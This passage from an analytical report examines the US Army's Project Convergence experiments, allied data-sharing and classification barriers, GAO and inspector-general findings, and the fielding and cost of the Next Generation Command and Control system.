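The link with Britain's Giraffe radar is only weak evidence that the rules on sharing had become looser. The UK government announced that the radar had connected to an American network used "to control and manage targets", and that the network was normally reserved for US forces, so someone made an exception or found an approved route. Breaking Defense described the purpose more modestly, as monitoring targets. Both descriptions fit a radar that sent British data into an American system, but neither makes clear whether American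 data came back, which is the flow that the NOFORN label restricts.

On 4 November 2022, while PC22 was still running, the United States and Britain signed an agreement to improve command and control together. Lt. Gen. Mary O'Brien, who directed the Joint Staff's command and communications branch, signed for the United States, and Lt. Gen. Tom Copinger-Symes of Strategic Command signed for Britain. Australia was not a party. According to Defense News, the agreement concentrated on making data compatible and on lessons from Project Convergence. Shared standards and principles were to connect JADC2 with Britain's similar plan, the Multi-Domain Integration Change Programme. This addresses the technical barrier to sharing data, but the published description includes no change to who may see classified data.

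### Where the barriers stand now

Much of this was still unsolved in 2025. GAO found that American operations centres largely relied on "swivel chair" work, in which analysts read data from several displays and type it into another system. Murray's four screens were the same problem. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely saw the original aim of connecting every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic and unhelpful.

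GAO called overly restrictive classification a significant hindrance. The officials it interviewed knew of no one working on a solution, and the leaders of CJADC2 said the matter was beyond their remit. Each service can decide how to classify its data but lacks the authority to move it between classification levels, which causes some of the longest delays. GAO recommended that the Pentagon identify and address such obstacles, and the Pentagon agreed. In another report, quoted by Defense Daily, GAO described overclassification as a long-standing problem in space operations with allies too.

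The Pentagon's inspector general examined the allied part of CJADC2 more closely in *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025). The evaluation found progress, but the Pentagon was still sharing classified information through many separate two-country networks. This old way of keeping secrets, building a network for a particular partner and guarding its edges, becomes unwieldy as the number of partners grows. Four partners can form 15 groups, counting each partner alone, and in the worst case every group would need its own network.

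The Pentagon wants to protect the data itself instead. Each item would carry a tag that records who may see it, and the system would check the identity of anyone who requests it. British and Japanese officers could then use the same network and see different data. This only works if everyone tags data the same way, and DoD OIG found that the allied networks had no tagging standard. It also concluded that the technology was developing faster than the policy.

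The Pentagon had also lacked a standard way to judge whether such a network was safe. It approved one in March 2025, which closed one of the inspector general's three recommendations. The other two were still open when the evaluation appeared that July. One asked for a tagging standard, and the other concerned the Secret and Below Releasable Environment (SABRE), which the Air Force is developing as the main network for allies. The Air Force had not defined what SABRE's first usable version must be able to do. The evaluators watched a demonstration in 2024 and could not tell how far SABRE would meet the need.

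More recent reports are more encouraging but less detailed. Williams (2026), in *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network*, reported in October that recent exercises had brought the Army and its foreign partners closer to a single-screen system. According to MeriTalk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered a new War Data Platform for combat and intelligence data. In 2025, officials had told GAO that there would be no single data store or connecting layer for the whole department. The DoD inspector general completed the *Evaluation of the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's Intelligence Sharing with Coalition Partners* (DoD OIG, 2026) in February, but the whole document is classified.

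Foreign partners used a commercial version of the tagging approach in Olympus Fires, a recent Pacific exercise. *GDIT puts Vion mission partner environment technology through its paces* (Harper, 2026) describes the kit, called Vion, which General Dynamics Information Technology paid to develop itself. Vion compares a user's identity with the tags on the data. Jason Myers, a vice president of the company, said this let only partners with the right clearances see each item. He gave no count of correct or mistaken releases. The company does not yet have a full Pentagon contract, but Myers said a couple of customers planned to support Vion's security accreditation and wider use.

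## What did the Army do with the lessons, and how good is the evidence?

The Army used some of what it learned at PC21 to plan PC22, and much of the equipment it is now sending to units resembles what it tried in the desert. Few sources credit the experiments for this, though, and the Army has published too little data for outsiders to tell how well most of the technology worked.

### Satellites, aircraft and a longer reach

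Three weeks after PC21 ended, Brig. Gen. Jeth Rey, who directed the Army's network modernisation team, described his main lessons at a meeting in Nashville. One was the value of several kinds of satellite. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, and come back down. The delay is much shorter with satellites in low orbit, but each one soon passes out of view. At PC21 the Army pooled military and commercial links in different orbits, so that software could move traffic to another link if an enemy jammed one. Rey said coverage had improved significantly but the pooling technology was still immature, according to C4ISRNET's *Five things the Army learned about its network at Project Convergence 21* (2021). He preferred to call the links "resilient" rather than "protected" because he didn't want senior leaders to think nobody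 could jam them.

Aircraft that relay radio signals mattered more than Rey's team had expected. Hills and the curve of the Earth block many radio links on the ground, and a relay overhead can avoid both obstacles. The aircraft at PC21 stayed up for 20 to 26 hours, and Rey wanted more than 48. He also expected them to fly undetected, which is difficult because their transmissions can reveal them.

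Richardson told the CSIS audience that a mesh network, in which each radio passes on traffic for the others, had extended a division commander's reach by more than 150 kilometres. He wanted the extra distance so that units could spread out in smaller groups and be harder to destroy. But he did not give the original reach or say what the network could carry at the longer distance, which matters because a chain of relays that can deliver a short text message may be far too slow for video.

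The network was weakest at the division level. A division commands several brigades of a few thousand soldiers each, and most of the equipment at PC21 was for brigades and smaller units. The sensors and autonomous systems that the division added strained the network more than Rey's team had expected, and the division's staff still could not see everything happening below them. C4ISRNET reported that the Army was reconsidering what network equipment to give its divisions.

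### What the Army changed

The clearest result of the lessons was PC22. Heininger reports that its network team set out to build on PC21's progress with airborne relays, satellite links and the data fabric. Richardson also made supplying troops under attack a larger part of PC22 and put Gen. Daly of Army Materiel Command in charge of that part. PC21 had tried using sensors to predict when equipment would need repair, and Magsig wanted similar data on every kind of supply.

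Lambert said that Project Convergence had led to some fixes in IBCS, the Army's command system for air and missile defence, before the system's formal operational test. He did not describe the fixes, but this is one of the few cases where an official linked the experiments to a change in a system the Army was about to buy.

Richardson also reviewed every requirements document his command had approved in the previous year. These documents set out what a new weapon must do, and the Army had usually written them as if each weapon would work alone. He checked what each weapon had to connect to and which message format it would use. Starting with the documents was sensible because changing one costs much less than changing a finished radio. He did not say how many documents he changed, and his review could not bind the other services.

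Laboratory testing before field trials was already a lesson of PC20, and PC21 confirmed its value.

Richardson also hoped the experiments would shorten formal testing, because the Army's testers were already collecting data on equipment they would later evaluate. That could save time if the equipment stayed the same, but soldiers kept rewriting the recognition software at PC21.

### Soldiers who can program

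The need for such soldiers was one of the lessons. Richardson argued that the Army needs its own programmers because "you're not going to have a contractor sitting right beside you" in a war. If the enemy covers its tanks with a new kind of netting, for instance, and a unit's software no longer recognises them, the unit cannot wait months for an update.

The Army had already begun to train such people. Its AI centre at Carnegie Mellon University offered master's degrees and technician training, and soldiers at its Software Factory in Austin wrote programs for Army problems. Richardson said some of the soldiers at PC21 had been in training for a couple of years, so the experiment tested an existing policy. Early in 2022 he brought the other services to Carnegie Mellon to see the programme.

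Lambert thought the services still faced the harder task of working out how to recruit programmers, train them and keep them in suitable jobs for a whole career. Neither man said how many programmers a division would need, or who would check a soldier's new code before a weapon used it.

### What outsiders can check

The Army first presented its findings in public on 16 February 2022, at CSIS. It gave commanders more detailed results at the secret and top secret levels. The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the radio signals that failed under jamming would be very useful to an enemy. Magsig would not say which of the eight waveforms had worked best. Lambert would not give the number of sensor and weapon combinations, although C4ISRNET published a figure.

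Secrecy also makes weak results hard to criticize. Lambert said the services came to the experiment with about 101 "learning demands", or things they wanted to find out. The officers did not go through these in public, so outsiders cannot tell how many the experiment answered. Richardson said the Army would improve some technologies and drop others, but did not name the ones it would drop.

The main public accounts give neither the number of AI trials nor an error rate. They include isolated results, such as the speed of the supply planning tool and FIRESTORM's failure to count the A-10s, which are useful but do not show how often a program was right. Even a perfect score means little without the number of attempts. Recognition software that misidentifies one vehicle in seven still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 20 in a row right, so if the Army reported only "no errors" after 20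 trials, the program could be quite poor.

More than 350 analysts and observers worked at PC22, according to Thompson, so the Army probably did not lack data. The Army could publish trial counts for some unclassified tasks, such as driving a supply truck, without helping an enemy much.

### The Heritage Foundation's warning

Thomas Spoehr, a retired Army lieutenant general at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, saw a risk in the project's popularity before PC21 began. His article *Project Convergence: Its Success Could Draw Army Astray* appeared on 16 November 2020. Spoehr admired PC20, partly because the Army had organised it quickly and cheaply and seemed willing to accept failures. In one failure, a Gray Eagle drone found a target and tried to order a second Gray Eagle to attack it, but the network connection dropped.

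Spoehr feared that the Army would become less willing to accept failures as the event grew. More money and attention make a failure more embarrassing, so organisers are tempted to arrange a demonstration they know will work. A very large experiment also changes so many things at once that analysts struggle to tell what caused a result. He recommended setting the questions early and admitting only the participants and systems that would help answer them.

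The project grew quickly, with roughly ten times as many technologies at PC22 as at PC20. The Army requested $90.8 million for PC22, according to Shephard Media's *US Army plans deeper experiments with cutting-edge systems in FY2023*.

Magsig mentioned Spoehr at CSIS and accepted much of his argument. He said the earlier Network Integration Evaluation had also begun with good intentions but had expanded until it was no longer useful. The Army was trying to avoid this by keeping Project Convergence to defined requirements. Lambert, whose centre had also analysed the older series, added that it had involved only the Army, with far fewer analysts and no good way to compare one year with the next.

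This was a fair answer about planning, since the board did settle its five questions before it chose the technologies, as Spoehr had advised. But the questions were so broad that almost any new radio, robot or missile could help answer one of them, so they did little to limit the event's size. PC22 also included a "demonstration delivery day" for senior leaders, when people would especially want to avoid a failure, though that does not prove that anyone arranged the results. Lambert's comparisons between years would be the best evidence against Spoehr's fear, but the Army has not made them public.

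### Was progress better than Washington believed?

At PC22, Wormuth, the Army secretary, said that people in Washington were sceptical and sometimes pessimistic about JADC2, but that the experiments showed the forces were "farther along" in sharing data across services and nations than critics realised. She also warned that the series could not remain "a set of cool experiments" and that the Army had to spread the results.

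The GAO report of April 2025, however, found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding investment in CJADC2 or measuring progress towards it, about six years after setting out the idea. Officials at several combatant commands, which run American military operations, could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2.

GAO also found that organisations often collected lessons from experiments but did not share them widely, so some might work on problems that others had already solved. This criticism was mainly about other series, especially the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), which the Pentagon's AI office runs about every three months. GAO mentioned Project Convergence only as the Army's contribution to CJADC2, so its finding does not show how the Army handled the lessons of PC21 and PC22.

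Wormuth and GAO could both be right. Engineers may have connected more systems than Washington knew while the Pentagon still had no way to measure its progress. But without such a measure, nobody can check her claim. GIDE offers a better example of possible evidence of progress. US Central Command told GAO that, after adopting methods from one GIDE event, it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. That figure also comes from an interested party and does not show whether the targets were correct, but it at least describes a change in real operations.

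The Pentagon agreed to set up a way to share lessons and partly agreed to create a framework, arguing that its existing process for managing investments could serve much of the same purpose. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open.

### Project Convergence after 2022

Before PC22, the Congressional Research Service asked what the Army planned for 2023 and beyond, and whether it would put the series into its multi-year budget plan. At the next main event, Capstone 4 in early 2024, the Army showed its chief of staff an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a new system of software, computers and radios for commanders. Soldiers tried NGC2 in a "proof of principle" at Capstone 5 in March 2025 (Heininger, 2025, *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence*). The Army also planned to hold experiments in the Pacific, from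 Hawaii to Guam and Australia (Judson, 2024, *Project Convergence to plant a flag in the Pacific*).

In October 2025 the Army merged Army Futures Command with its training and doctrine command, but the experiments continued. Capstone 6 ran at Fort Irwin from 20 to 29 July 2026, with nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. It was the largest event in the series but had just over 90 technologies, less than a third of PC22's total. It concentrated on NGC2, which is closer to what Spoehr had recommended, although no source suggests that the Army was following his advice.

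Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 there, told Axios that the shared display of friendly and enemy positions had worked well (*Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026). Soldiers gave a more mixed account to a DefenseScoop reporter who spent four days at the event (*'Ready, but not done'*, 2026). Equipment overheated, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Equipment also lost its connection fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. The U.S. Army's own account, *Army leaders* (2026), includes the claim that NGC2 shortens the chain from target to strike, but it gives no times.

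### Next Generation Command and Control

NGC2 has four layers. Radios and satellite links move the data, computers store and process it, a data layer gives every program the same information, and applications present it to soldiers. Several of its features match the lessons of 2021 and 2022. The Army tested it with a whole division, and it combines artillery, supply and airspace management, which might help with the airspace problems of PC22.

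The resemblance does not prove that Project Convergence was the cause. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) traces NGC2's predecessor, a quicker upgrade called C2 Fix, to lessons from the war in Ukraine. C2 Fix used antennas for satellites in low and geostationary orbit, and drones that lift antennas to extend a radio's range. Rey had praised similar ideas after PC21, but GAO does not mention PC21 or PC22 as a source. The link to later events is much firmer, since the Army used Capstone 6 as NGC2's main test with a full division.

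The Army Test and Evaluation Command also writes detailed reports on NGC2's smaller trials, and GAO's auditors drew on them. In one report, on a trial in early 2026, the command judged the radio and satellite links resilient but acknowledged that the trial had not tested them to their limits. Future tests were to cover poor connections and simpler translation of data. The Army was already working on both problems at PC21, more than four years earlier.

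GAO approved of the way the Army used soldiers' feedback to change NGC2. Its main concern was whether the Army could afford to equip everyone. The Army hopes to supply 11 divisions and four corps by the end of the 2032 financial year, but GAO found no detailed schedule of which units would receive the system in which year, and no estimate of its lifetime cost. The Army had requested about $3.3 billion for 2026, roughly 89 per cent of it for computing infrastructure and communications links. About 4 per cent was for the data layer, which should address PC21's biggest problem.

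Equipping the 4th Infantry Division cost more than $1 billion. If every division cost that much, equipping 11 would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the four corps or later upkeep. The real figure could be higher or lower, because an armoured division costs more to equip than an airborne one.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations but said the Army had already done much of the work. It said a schedule now listed units by year and officials were checking a cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*. Those projections assume that NGC2 stays fully funded, and the Army is asking Congress for nearly $4 billion for the next fiscal year.

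Meanwhile, III Armored Corps started to receive the communications and computing layers in September 2026, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026), and I Corps was due to get its first software in October. That month the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026).
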